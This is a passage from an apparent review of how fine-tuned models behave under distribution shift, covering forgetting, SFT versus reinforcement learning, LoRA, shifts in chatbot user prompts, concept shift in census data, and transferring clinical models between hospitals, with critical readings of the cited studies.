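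More data of the same kind did not help much either. Oh and Gobet doubled the training data four times, and the 14-billion-parameter model's score improved by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every subset included all 160 experiments, so each doubling added only participants. Oh and Gobet suspect that more kinds of experiment would help more, but they did not test this.

Critics of such models have suspected that they predict the next choice only from the pattern of earlier choices, not from the content of the experiment. Oh and Gobet tested this on 27 experiments that were in the models' training data. When they removed the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When they also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than chance. The predictions therefore depend on the content of the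 experiment, at least for experiments in the training data.

### Forgetting how to write ordinary code

Oh and Gobet mention that their fine-tuning also had a measurable cost to abilities far from the training data. A study of drawing programs gives figures for that kind of cost. Wen, Staub and Singla (2026), in *TURTLEAI*, tested models that receive a picture and have to write a Python program that draws it. Many of the pictures come from an online platform that teaches programming to children in grades 3 to 6. Wen and colleagues generated 738,126 training examples from ten hand-made ones and fine-tuned several models on them. They then ran two general programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, that have nothing to do with drawing. These are the success rates for two sizes of the model Qwen2-VL, in per cent:

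| Test | 7 billion weights, before | 7 billion, after | 72 billion weights, before | 72 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing tasks from the platform | 1.0 | 28.4 | 11.8 | 35.3 |
| The same tasks, sketched by hand | 0.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 70.7 | 28.0 | 85.4 | 67.7 |
| MBPP+ | 55.3 | 33.1 | 77.5 | 73.5 |

The larger model tripled its success rate on clean pictures, but on 102 hand-drawn copies of the same pictures its success rate fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, a difference of one drawing. A third model, Pixtral-12B, solved 10 hand-drawn tasks after fine-tuning, up from 3, when the training examples included a description of the picture and a step-by-step explanation of the code. Without these additions it solved none, although its success rate on clean pictures more than doubled. Each round of generating more examples of the same kind made the training set almost ten times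 larger, but Pixtral's results on the hand-drawn tasks stopped improving after the first round.

The smaller Qwen2-VL model lost 43 and 22 points on the general tests, and the larger one lost 18 and 4. Wen and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to retain general knowledge. This is plausible, but only two models are weak evidence, and the smaller one may have had to change more because it started at 1% on the drawing tasks. Surprisingly, the models got worse at Python even though fine-tuning had trained them to write only Python. We cannot tell from pass rates whether a model has lost the knowledge or has only picked up the habit of writing drawing programs.

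### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images.

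One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The other task was navigating city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always includes the rule that applies, so the correct answer to a given prompt never changes. In the terms used earlier, this is covariate shift, and a single model could be right under both rules.

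Chu and colleagues also changed the images, from black card suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation. The figures are out-of-distribution (OOD) scores in per cent.

| Task and change | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
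| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new rule | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score in every row. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the model kept giving compass directions despite a prompt instructing it not to. The rule never varied in training, so the data did not reward the model for attending to it. A developer who fine-tunes on one group's data and hopes to serve a second group by naming it in the prompt could have the same problem.

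The paper's title overstates the experimental results. The starting model had already been through some supervised fine-tuning. Without that step, reinforcement learning failed completely because the original model's rambling answers could not earn a score. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a model after too much supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, a checking program reported what was wrong with an answer and let the model try again. In the text card game, ten rounds of checking improved the OOD score by 6 points, while a single round improved it by only half a point.

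*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, but looks for the reason in the training data and proposes filtering the supervised examples to close the gap. It also cites a counterexample in which fairly small models reasoned better after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning. The source of the training answers may therefore matter more than the algorithm, and experiments on forgetting have led to a similar conclusion.

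### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked which of the two methods makes a model forget more when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best combinations of accuracy on the new task and on old ones. They measured the language models' old abilities with six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions.

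Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task while barely changing scores on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp loss.

To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model. If the original model gives answer y to input x with probability π₀(y|x), and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability π(y|x), then the divergence for that input is

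KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over inputs from the new task. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the fine-tuned model has become very unlikely to give answers that the original often gave.

For example, a question might have two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One fine-tuned model gives them with probabilities 0.735, 0.245 and 0.02, so A is still three times as likely as B. Another, trained on examples in which the answer was always B, gives them with probabilities 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02. Both fine-tuned models are right 98% of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.30 for the first and 2.60 for the second.

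Reinforcement learning tends to keep the original proportions among the model's correct answers. The model can be rewarded only for answers it already gives, so training shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones without favouring one correct answer over another. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the basic form of reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct model closest to the original. Their proof measures closeness with KL(π‖π₀), which differs slightly from the best predictor of forgetting, the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the end point depends on which correct answers the developer supplied.

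They tested the idea on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%. Changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%, and changes in its weights explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

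The low figure for activations suggests that how far features move is a poor guide to what a model forgets, which bears on the previous section's account of feature distortion. But the comparison comes from one very small network, and it concerns an old task rather than new data for the task being learned.

Correlations like these could arise without KL divergence being the cause, so the experiments in which Shenfeld and colleagues chose the training answers are more persuasive. For the digit network, they calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

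In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because the model trained on its own current answers, not because it also learned from wrong ones. On the chemistry questions, a version that ignored wrong answers protected old abilities about as well as the standard version. A method that used wrong answers from a different model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by repeatedly sampling answers from the model and training it on the correct ones.

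This works less well when the original model is rarely right. If it answers correctly only 10% of the time, the smallest possible KL divergence for a model that is right 98% of the time is about 3.2, more than for the model in the example that switched to B. If the same relation between divergence and forgetting holds across tasks, every method would cause some forgetting in this case. The same would apply to a group whose correct answers differ greatly from the model's usual ones. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why divergence on a new task should damage old abilities, and they have not tested the relation in the largest models.

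### LoRA and full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Biderman and colleagues, found that LoRA adapters, which restrict how the weights can change, preserve more of a model's old abilities than full fine-tuning does, but how much more depends on the subject. The paper scored models on abilities they had before fine-tuning, so a higher score means less forgetting. After training on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code, a model scored 0.545 with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with a rank-256 adapter. After fine-tuning on coding instructions and answers, it scored 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter. Fine-tuning on mathematics instructions showed almost no difference, with scores of 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for a rank-256 adapter.

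*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared LoRA adapters with fully fine-tuned models that fitted the new task equally well, and found that the fully fine-tuned models forgot more in every task tested. The adapters' protection against forgetting therefore does not come only from learning less of the new task. Learning less also reduces forgetting, but a developer could get that benefit by stopping full fine-tuning early.

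The same paper found an exception. At high learning rates, adapters added strong new directions to the weight matrices that were unlike any in the pretrained model. The paper calls these intruder dimensions. In a test with RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, adapters with many intruder dimensions caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) likewise reports a substantial loss of old abilities with plain LoRA. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for those abilities recovered about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further, but the model learned the new task more slowly or less well. Using a broader set of old data to estimate which weights were important made the penalty work better. This fits the results for the atomistic models in the previous section, where LoRA alone was not enough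 and the reliable method was to mix in old examples.

### Whether LoRA widens the gaps between groups

Low-rank adapters might serve small groups worse, and forgetting less on average would hardly make up for that. Other ways of limiting what a model can fit, such as deleting some of its weights or adding noise during training to protect privacy, reduce accuracy most for minorities.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image models and two language models of 7 billion weights. The image models judged the age or gender of people in photographs, and their accuracy was compared between racial groups. The language models detected hate speech in short texts, which were grouped by the people they were about, such as Buddhists or Christians. Each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and sexuality)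 had between 6,081 and 13,976 texts. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall accuracy, sometimes only at a higher rank, so lower overall accuracy could not explain a difference between groups.

Ding and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The accuracy for the worst-served group and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups were mostly about the same with either method. With the smaller image model, ViT-Base, LoRA was less accurate than the other method at judging the age of Black people, the worst-served group, and its error rates in judging gender differed more between racial groups. Both disadvantages disappeared when they repeated the test with a stronger image model, Swin-v2-Large. The rank of the adapter had little effect on the gaps.

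Whether a model looks fair can also depend on the measure used. For a model that labels photographs "female" or "male", equalised odds difference compares error rates across groups, separately for women and for men. Demographic parity difference compares only how often the model answers "female" for each group. On the gender task with ViT-Base, LoRA looked less fair by equalised odds but not by demographic parity.

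These results are reassuring for a developer choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning for a shared model, but they are less informative about separate adapters for separate groups. Ding and colleagues tested on a random fifth of the same data, so every group in the test was also in training, in about the same proportion. They also did not measure whether either method helps people from a group that the training data left out.

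### Longer pretraining

More pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning, contrary to what developers usually assume. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, to follow instructions. One version had been pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The version with 30% more pretraining scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

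Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They attribute it to the weights becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that any later change, including fine-tuning, does more damage. This explanation is compatible with the KL results, because the same change to more sensitive weights would alter the model's answers more. It also means the pretrained model with the best benchmark scores may not be the best one to fine-tune.

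How much the weights change depends partly on the learning rate, and a follow-up paper, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), examines that connection. One comparison on a model with a billion weights is not enough to establish where the danger begins for larger models. But a developer with access to several checkpoints of the same model could also fine-tune an earlier one and compare the results.

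### Fine-tuning against few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, avoids forgetting altogether because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains a few worked examples followed by the new question. Several researchers also concluded that prompting handles out-of-distribution (OOD) data better than fine-tuning does.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues argued in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) that the comparison was unfair. Most earlier studies had prompted very large models and fine-tuned small ones, for instance GPT-3 (175 billion weights) and RoBERTa-large (350 million). Larger models do better on OOD data anyway, so size alone could have explained the difference.

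To test this, Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of one model family, OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, and gave both methods 16 examples. In the main task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, uses sentence pairs that share most of their words, so a model that has learned to answer "yes" whenever the words overlap makes mistakes. Because results vary a lot with the choice of examples, they repeated the experiment with ten different sets.

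Comparing models of different sizes reproduced the earlier conclusion. With examples from the RTE dataset, prompting a model with 30 billion weights was 11 points more accurate on HANS than fine-tuning one with 125 million. When the models were the same size, that 11-point lead disappeared. Fine-tuning led by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and by 11 at 13 billion, and prompting led by 2 at 30 billion. With examples from the MNLI dataset, fine-tuning led by 9 points at 6.7 billion and by 8 at 13 billion, and the methods tied at 30 billion. Below 3 billion weights, the methods never differed by more than 3 points on either dataset.

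The objection therefore holds for these tasks, though fine-tuning was not reliably good either, and results varied widely between sets of examples. On a third task, recognising paraphrases, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer, so that task shows little about either method. The choice of when to stop training also made a large difference. Only the largest models did well on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues chose the stopping point by ID accuracy, but smaller ones also did well when they chose it by OOD accuracy. About 50 OOD examples were enough to judge how well a model with 13 billion weights would do, and many developers could collect that many for a new group.

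The OPT models date from 2022 and accept only 2,048 tokens, too few for even 32 of the RTE examples. Oh and Gobet's experiment also serves as a more recent comparison of the same kind, and most of its models accept sixteen times as many tokens. Its untuned models also had a prompt full of examples, which were the participant's earlier choices. On new participants, the fine-tuned models did better than the untuned ones at all eight comparable sizes, by 0.188 on average. The gain was smallest, 0.138, for the largest model, which could already learn more from the prompt.

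## What happens when the people using the model change

In Oh and Gobet's experiment, the new participants took the same tests as the people in the training data. Chatbot users, by contrast, bring new kinds of request and change their habits as they learn what the model can do. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a method they call LENS to measure how much real requests differ between periods, kinds of user and places, and how those differences affect the performance of fine-tuned models.

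### What LENS compared

The data come from WildChat, a collection of a million requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 different English prompts, each with the OpenAI model's answer, and divided them in three separate ways: by time, by user group and by place. They split the prompts into twelve equal batches in date order, which they call months. They treated each internet address as a person and grouped people by how early they first appeared and how many requests they sent per day, which gave eight groups with enough data. They also chose nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

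Each comparison uses two fine-tuned copies of the same language model. If the test prompts come from California, the target-trained copy has learned from other Californian prompts, and the source-trained copy from prompts from somewhere else, such as Tokyo. Both copies answer the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, picks the better answer in each pair or declares a tie. LENS therefore measures how far the source-trained copy falls short of the target-trained copy, not how much either has changed from the pretrained model.

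Seegmiller and Preum ran each of the 192 settings with Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For each model and each of the 27 source datasets, they trained rank-8 LoRA adapters to imitate the OpenAI answers, which gave 81 source-trained models. GPT-4o judged 57,600 pairs of answers in total.

Seegmiller and Preum used four scores to measure how much the prompts themselves differed, and MAUVE separated the datasets best. The language model turns 1,000 prompts from each dataset into lists of numbers, which MAUVE sorts into clusters of similar prompts. MAUVE then compares how the two datasets are spread over the clusters, using the KL divergence of each dataset from various mixtures of the two. A score near 1 means both datasets contain the same kinds of prompt in about the same proportions, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

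| What differs | Settings | MAUVE | Source-trained model loses | Source-trained model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 pairs | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average share of comparisons that the source-trained model lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy. It does not measure how much better the winning answers were. If GPT-4o rated every target-trained answer as very slightly clearer, the loss rate would be 100%.

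The 44% loss rate for time is close to no effect, because two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of comparisons. When ties are left out, the target-trained model won 54% of the comparisons over time, though the losses tended to grow as the gap between the training and test months widened. For user groups and places, it won 98% and 99% of comparisons, again leaving out ties. A larger base model did not help. On user groups, the 14-billion-weight model lost 89% of comparisons, against 85% for Llama3-8B.

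### Why user groups and time periods give such different results

Seegmiller and Preum conclude that performance falls as prompts become less alike. That may hold within each kind of change, but it cannot explain why the loss rate was twice as high across user groups as across time periods. By all four scores, user groups resembled each other more than time periods did. For example, the model trained on Tokyo prompts and tested on Californian ones lost 77% of its comparisons, even though its MAUVE score of 0.54 was the same as the average over time.

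The experiment's design probably explains part of this. For user groups and places, the target-trained model learned only from the target, and the source-trained model saw none of it. For time, the target-trained model learned from a random sample of all months up to and including the test month. When the test month is month 7, counting from 0, only about an eighth of its 10,000 training prompts come from that month. If the source-trained model learned from months 0 to 3, half of the target-trained model's prompts come from those same four months. This makes the two training sets similar, so the two models should be similar too. A fair comparison would give the target the same share of the training data in every case.

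The same people can also appear in both training and test data. Seegmiller and Preum kept test prompts out of the target-trained model's training set, but they divided each group's data by prompt, not by person. In 90 pairs of prompts that they read, they found that heavy users often sent variations of one template, such as a request for a very short reply to a message, with strict instructions about format. A target-trained model could therefore have been trained on dozens of near-copies of a test prompt. Data grouped by place may have the same problem. Two of the Pennsylvania prompts printed in the paper are requests for scripts about American college sport, and two from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed story", which suggests that a few heavy users may account for much of a state's data.

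Templates are unlikely to explain the whole effect, however. Only three of the eight user groups consist of heavy users, and Seegmiller and Preum describe light users' prompts as varied. The loss rate also barely changed between settings, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, whereas it should depend strongly on the target group if templates caused most of the effect.

Better training data in some groups cannot explain the result either. The paper compares each pair of groups in both directions, so a model with better data should also win when tested on the other group, and almost none did. The paper does not describe swapping the order of the answers, so GPT-4o might have favoured whichever it read first. But a fixed preference should also have distorted the comparisons over time, which came out nearly even.

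The loss rate has no control. The 72 pairs of random samples in the table have only MAUVE scores, and the appendices don't compare the outputs of two models trained on different random samples. Such models should win about equally often. If they did, and the target-trained model still won nearly every time on prompts from people new to both models, the case for a large group effect would be strong. Koh and colleagues split their Amazon reviews so that the test reviewers were new to the model.

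The results over time are fairly reassuring for developers, since a model fine-tuned on older requests did only slightly worse than one fine-tuned with some newer data. For groups and places, GPT-4o consistently preferred models trained on the target's own prompts. It is still unclear how much of that advantage comes from the group and how much from particular people in it. The places also differ partly in language, because the English filter let through at least one Paris prompt in French.

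### When the correct answer changes

LENS mainly studies covariate shift. OpenAI models wrote the training answers for every group, and the judge did not know who had sent a prompt, so differences in what groups want from the same request could hardly affect the result. In many applications, those differences are the main problem. For example, when a model is tuned to national opinion, people in two countries can give different answers to the same survey question.

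Concept shift is harder to deal with because data from the old group may contain no trace of it. Suppose a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from age, occupation and working hours. The records do not include whether the person lives in a high-wage area. Call that missing fact z. The probability that the model needs is then an average over its possible values:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, z) · p(z|x)

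Among 40-year-old nurses who work the same hours, suppose 80% of those in high-wage areas earn more than $50,000, compared with 30% of those elsewhere. In a state where 80% of these nurses live in high-wage areas, 70% of the whole group earn more than $50,000. In a state where only 20% live in high-wage areas, 40% of the group do. A model trained in the first state will predict a high income for all these nurses and be wrong about 60% of them in the second.

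More data from the first state would only make the model's 70% estimate more precise. Unlabelled records from the second state wouldn't help either, since the nurses' records look the same in both states. With a covariate shift, by contrast, unlabelled records at least show which inputs have become more common, and the old labels are still correct for them.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied this problem with data from the American Community Survey, a large official survey of US households. Their models predicted whether a person earns at least $50,000, whether a young adult has the same address as a year before, and whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. They trained models in one state and tested them in another, which gave 2,550 pairs of states for each of the three tasks, or 7,650 in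 all. When they split the loss of accuracy between states into its two sources, most of it came from concept shift.

They wrote each row of the table as text ("The [feature name] is [value]") and passed it through a pretrained language model, which turned it into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network on data from 20,000 people in the source state to predict the answer from those numbers, leaving the language model unchanged. The idea was that the language model might contain information about the missing facts, such as how an occupation relates to pay.

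In the 500 pairs of states with the strongest concept shift, the language-model features alone raised the network's macro-F1 score by 2.4 points on income and 9.9 on change of address, but lowered it on health insurance, compared with the same kind of network on the original table. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the small network on 32 labelled people from the target state. On health insurance, this added 5.4 points in the 500 hardest pairs and put the method 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost, a standard method built from decision trees. The average gain over all 2,550 pairs was only 1.2 points, so a few local labels help most where the relation between input and answer has changed most.

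The true number of labels is 64, because Zeng and colleagues used another 32 labelled people from the target state to choose the training settings, including for the models they did not fine-tune. When they used all 64 to choose settings, the results were clearly worse than with an even split on two tasks and about the same on income. The fine-tuning method made little difference, and LoRA did about as well as updating the whole small network. Adding a Wikipedia text about each state's economy improved the fine-tuned model's health-insurance predictions by 1.4 points on average but worsened its predictions about addresses.

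An older theorem that the paper cites helps to explain why so few labels can matter, and why they have limits. It applies to a model trained on a mixture of source and target examples, where α is the weight on the target examples. Compared with the best possible model for the target, the extra error is at most

sampling error + 2(1 − α) · d + 2(1 − α) · λ.

Here d measures how far the inputs differ between the two states, and λ is the lowest total error that any single model can have in both. For the nurses, a model that always predicts a high income is wrong 30% of the time in the first state and 60% in the second, a total of 90%. Two separate models would total 70%, because the second could predict a low income and be wrong 40% of the time. The extra 20 points come from using one model for both states, and more source data would not reduce them.

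Raising α reduces both shift terms, but it also makes the model depend on very few people. With 20,000 source examples and 32 target examples, giving the 32 half of the total weight would halve those terms but multiply the sampling error by about 12, compared with weighting every person equally. Better features could reduce the need for this trade-off by lowering λ itself. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the language-model features do this, though they did not measure it. They also point out that such bounds are far too loose to predict a neural network's actual error, so the theorem is useful only for understanding the trade-off.

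### Moving a model to another hospital

Hospitals often face both kinds of shift. *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of concept shift in CT scans. Chinese radiologists reread scans that had been labelled positive for hiatal hernia, a condition in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm. The scans came from CT-RATE, a public collection. They judged that only 33.9% of the scans showed a hernia worth reporting under local practice. A model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would therefore raise a false alarm on about two thirds of these scans by the Chinese hospital's standard.

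Most clinical studies report the AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5, or 50%, is no better than chance. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* used it to compare models from three Dutch hospitals, testing each model at all three. The figures are in per cent.

| Model trained at | Tested at Maasstad | Tested at OLVG | Tested at Amsterdam UMC |
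|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 70.9 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| OLVG | 70.5 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 69.2 | 71.0 | 76.5 |
| Maasstad and OLVG together | 70.9 | 74.0 | 71.1 |

No hospital did better with an outside model than with its own, but the losses varied widely. Maasstad could have used OLVG's model and lost almost nothing, whereas OLVG would have lost 5 points with Maasstad's. The study attributes this to OLVG's patients including people like Maasstad's but also many others. How well a model transfers between two hospitals therefore depends on the direction as well as on how similar they are. Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, lost at least 5 points with any outside model.

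Losses on images can be larger, and models that lose similar amounts of accuracy may need different fixes. In *NeuroPlast*, a model trained to detect pneumonia on children's chest X-rays from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases but cleared only 59.4% of healthy patients. Its AUC was 0.949, meaning it still usually scored pneumonia cases above healthy patients, so a higher threshold for calling an image pneumonia might recover much of the accuracy. A skin cancer model moved from Vienna to Barcelona fell from 81.7% accuracy to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. It already missed more than half of melanomas in Vienna, so a hospital would need to do more than adjust the threshold.

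Results on patients like those in the training data are also a poor guide to which model will do best on other patients. *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (2026) compared models that predict a genetic mutation in brain tumours from scans. On an outside group of patients, every model lost between 0.10 and 0.30 AUROC, and the ranking reversed. Two pretrained image models did best there, with an AUROC of about 0.74, while models that used hand-designed measurements of the tumour lost more. One of the two, BrainDINO, became badly calibrated, with predicted probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by 0.26 on average. A doctor who relied on those probabilities could be misled, even though BrainDINO ranked patients better than most of the other models did.

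### What local fine-tuning recovers

A modest amount of local training can undo much of the loss. Li and colleagues' CT model had an average AUC of 70.5% at a Chinese hospital before local training and 82.1% after fine-tuning on the hospital's scans. The researchers held back a fifth of the local scans for testing.

The change was larger still in intensive care. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) used records from a Boston hospital to pretrain a model and fine-tune it on 18 prediction tasks, such as death and the need for ventilation. Without further training, the model averaged an AUROC of about 0.65 on three outside datasets. On one of them, HiRID, fine-tuning with 1% of the local labels (about 300 of 31,517 intensive care stays) raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on which part of each patient's record the model received.

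Such a large jump from so few patients suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed and had trouble with the form of the records. The HiRID records average 3,471 events per stay and cover 38 kinds of measurement, compared with 604 events and 951 kinds in the Boston data used for fine-tuning. Missing measurements alone were probably not the main cause of the trouble, since the model did well on Boston patients when Jang and colleagues cut the list to 72.

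A fine-tuned model that recovers its lost accuracy does not always beat a model trained locally. On most of the outside datasets, Jang and colleagues' model needed only 30% of the local data to outperform the same network trained from scratch on all of it. The exception was eICU, which has 127,549 stays. In predicting death in intensive care on that dataset, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.864, and the best earlier model in their comparison scored 0.860. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) found that models moved between hospitals came close to locally trained ones after fine-tuning on all the local data, but did not report a general advantage over them.

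In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison. They used 122,251 intensive care stays from three US health systems (one in Chicago, one in Boston, and the Northwestern Medicine network). Experts had already converted the records to a common format, so differences in coding should have mattered less than in the HiRID case. The researchers pretrained an event model to predict the next entry in a patient's record, then trained a simple classifier on its features to predict 12 outcomes. They compared this approach with LightGBM, another method built from decision trees.

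| Model | Trained and tested at the same site | Moved to another site | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |

Burkhart and colleagues conclude that the event model transfers much better than LightGBM, but the comparison may not be like for like. Their description of the method suggests that they fitted the event model's final classifiers on labelled patients from the receiving site, while LightGBM had no local training. If so, the event model received a form of linear probing at the new hospital, and some of its advantage comes from local labels. A hospital with plenty of records could also train LightGBM on its own patients. That approach scored 0.793, slightly better than the event model transferred from another site.

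Pooling the records of all three systems raised the event model's average only from 0.810 to 0.816. Outside data were most useful to a hospital with few patients of its own. When Burkhart and colleagues limited the local training data, a model trained jointly at the other two sites generally did better until the local model had data from roughly 3,000 patients, though that number varied by site and measure. According to their summary of *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023), a health-record model from Stanford could quickly match the best local performance in Boston and Toronto after further pretraining on local records.

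Studies of medical images support the same conclusion. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a family of models for three-dimensional scans, which partner institutions fine-tuned and tested on their own data. Pretraining helped at every site, and most where data were scarce. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared an adapted general-purpose image model with networks trained from scratch to outline organs or lesions. The adapted model did better on every outside dataset. On data like the training data, the networks trained from scratch were competitive when they had plenty of examples, and they drew boundaries more precisely. The adapted model also missed small lesions more often, which could matter more to a hospital than its average score.

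Nobody knows how similar two hospitals' patients must be for fine-tuning to work better than training a new model from scratch. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes adapting a model only for the kinds of patient that both hospitals treat, and notes that nobody has systematically studied how much overlap this requires. A hospital with little data will also struggle to tell whether fine-tuning has worked. In *A deep learning model based on ultrasound imaging*, researchers took a model that distinguishes cancerous from benign fluid around the lungs and fine-tuned it on 60 images from outside the original patient group. Its AUC was 0.753 on the remaining outside patients, against 0.814 on the original group, but the 95% confidence interval for the outside patients ran from 0.596 to 0.885, so the model could be little better than chance for them or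 better than it was for the original group.

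## How the division into groups decides which training data help

A hospital with only a few hundred labelled scans can add scans from elsewhere, but it must decide which are relevant. Suppose it wants its model to do better on a 70-year-old woman whose chest X-ray came from a portable scanner. If it divides patients by age, it will look for more X-rays of people over 60, from any scanner, whereas if it divides them by scanner, it will look for more portable X-rays, from patients of any age. One of these choices may improve the model while the other makes no difference.

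Developers often define groups by something they already record, such as a person's age, hospital or number of chatbot requests. When nobody knows which attribute matters, a developer can look for groups in the model's mistakes. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested one such method, Just Train Twice. It trains a first model briefly, on the assumption that this model will rely on shortcuts. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats every example the first one got wrong. A related method, GEORGE, uses clustering to find hidden groups. Neither method needs group labels for its training data. However, some of a model's mistakes may come from mislabelled examples rather than a neglected group.

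### A formula for the value of a group's own data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's loss depends on the training data:

loss of group g ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The first term shrinks only with more examples from the group, the second shrinks with more examples from any group, and δ is the loss that no amount of data removes. The constants σ², τ² and δ can differ between groups. If σ² is zero, an example from the group reduces its loss no more than an example from another group does.

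Suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 examples, with p = q = 0.5, τ² = 1 and δ = 0.05. The last two terms add up to 0.06. If σ² = 1, raising the group's share of the examples from 5% to 20% cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.082. If σ² = 0.1, the same change cuts the loss only from 0.064 to 0.062, so the developer might do better to spend the money on something else.

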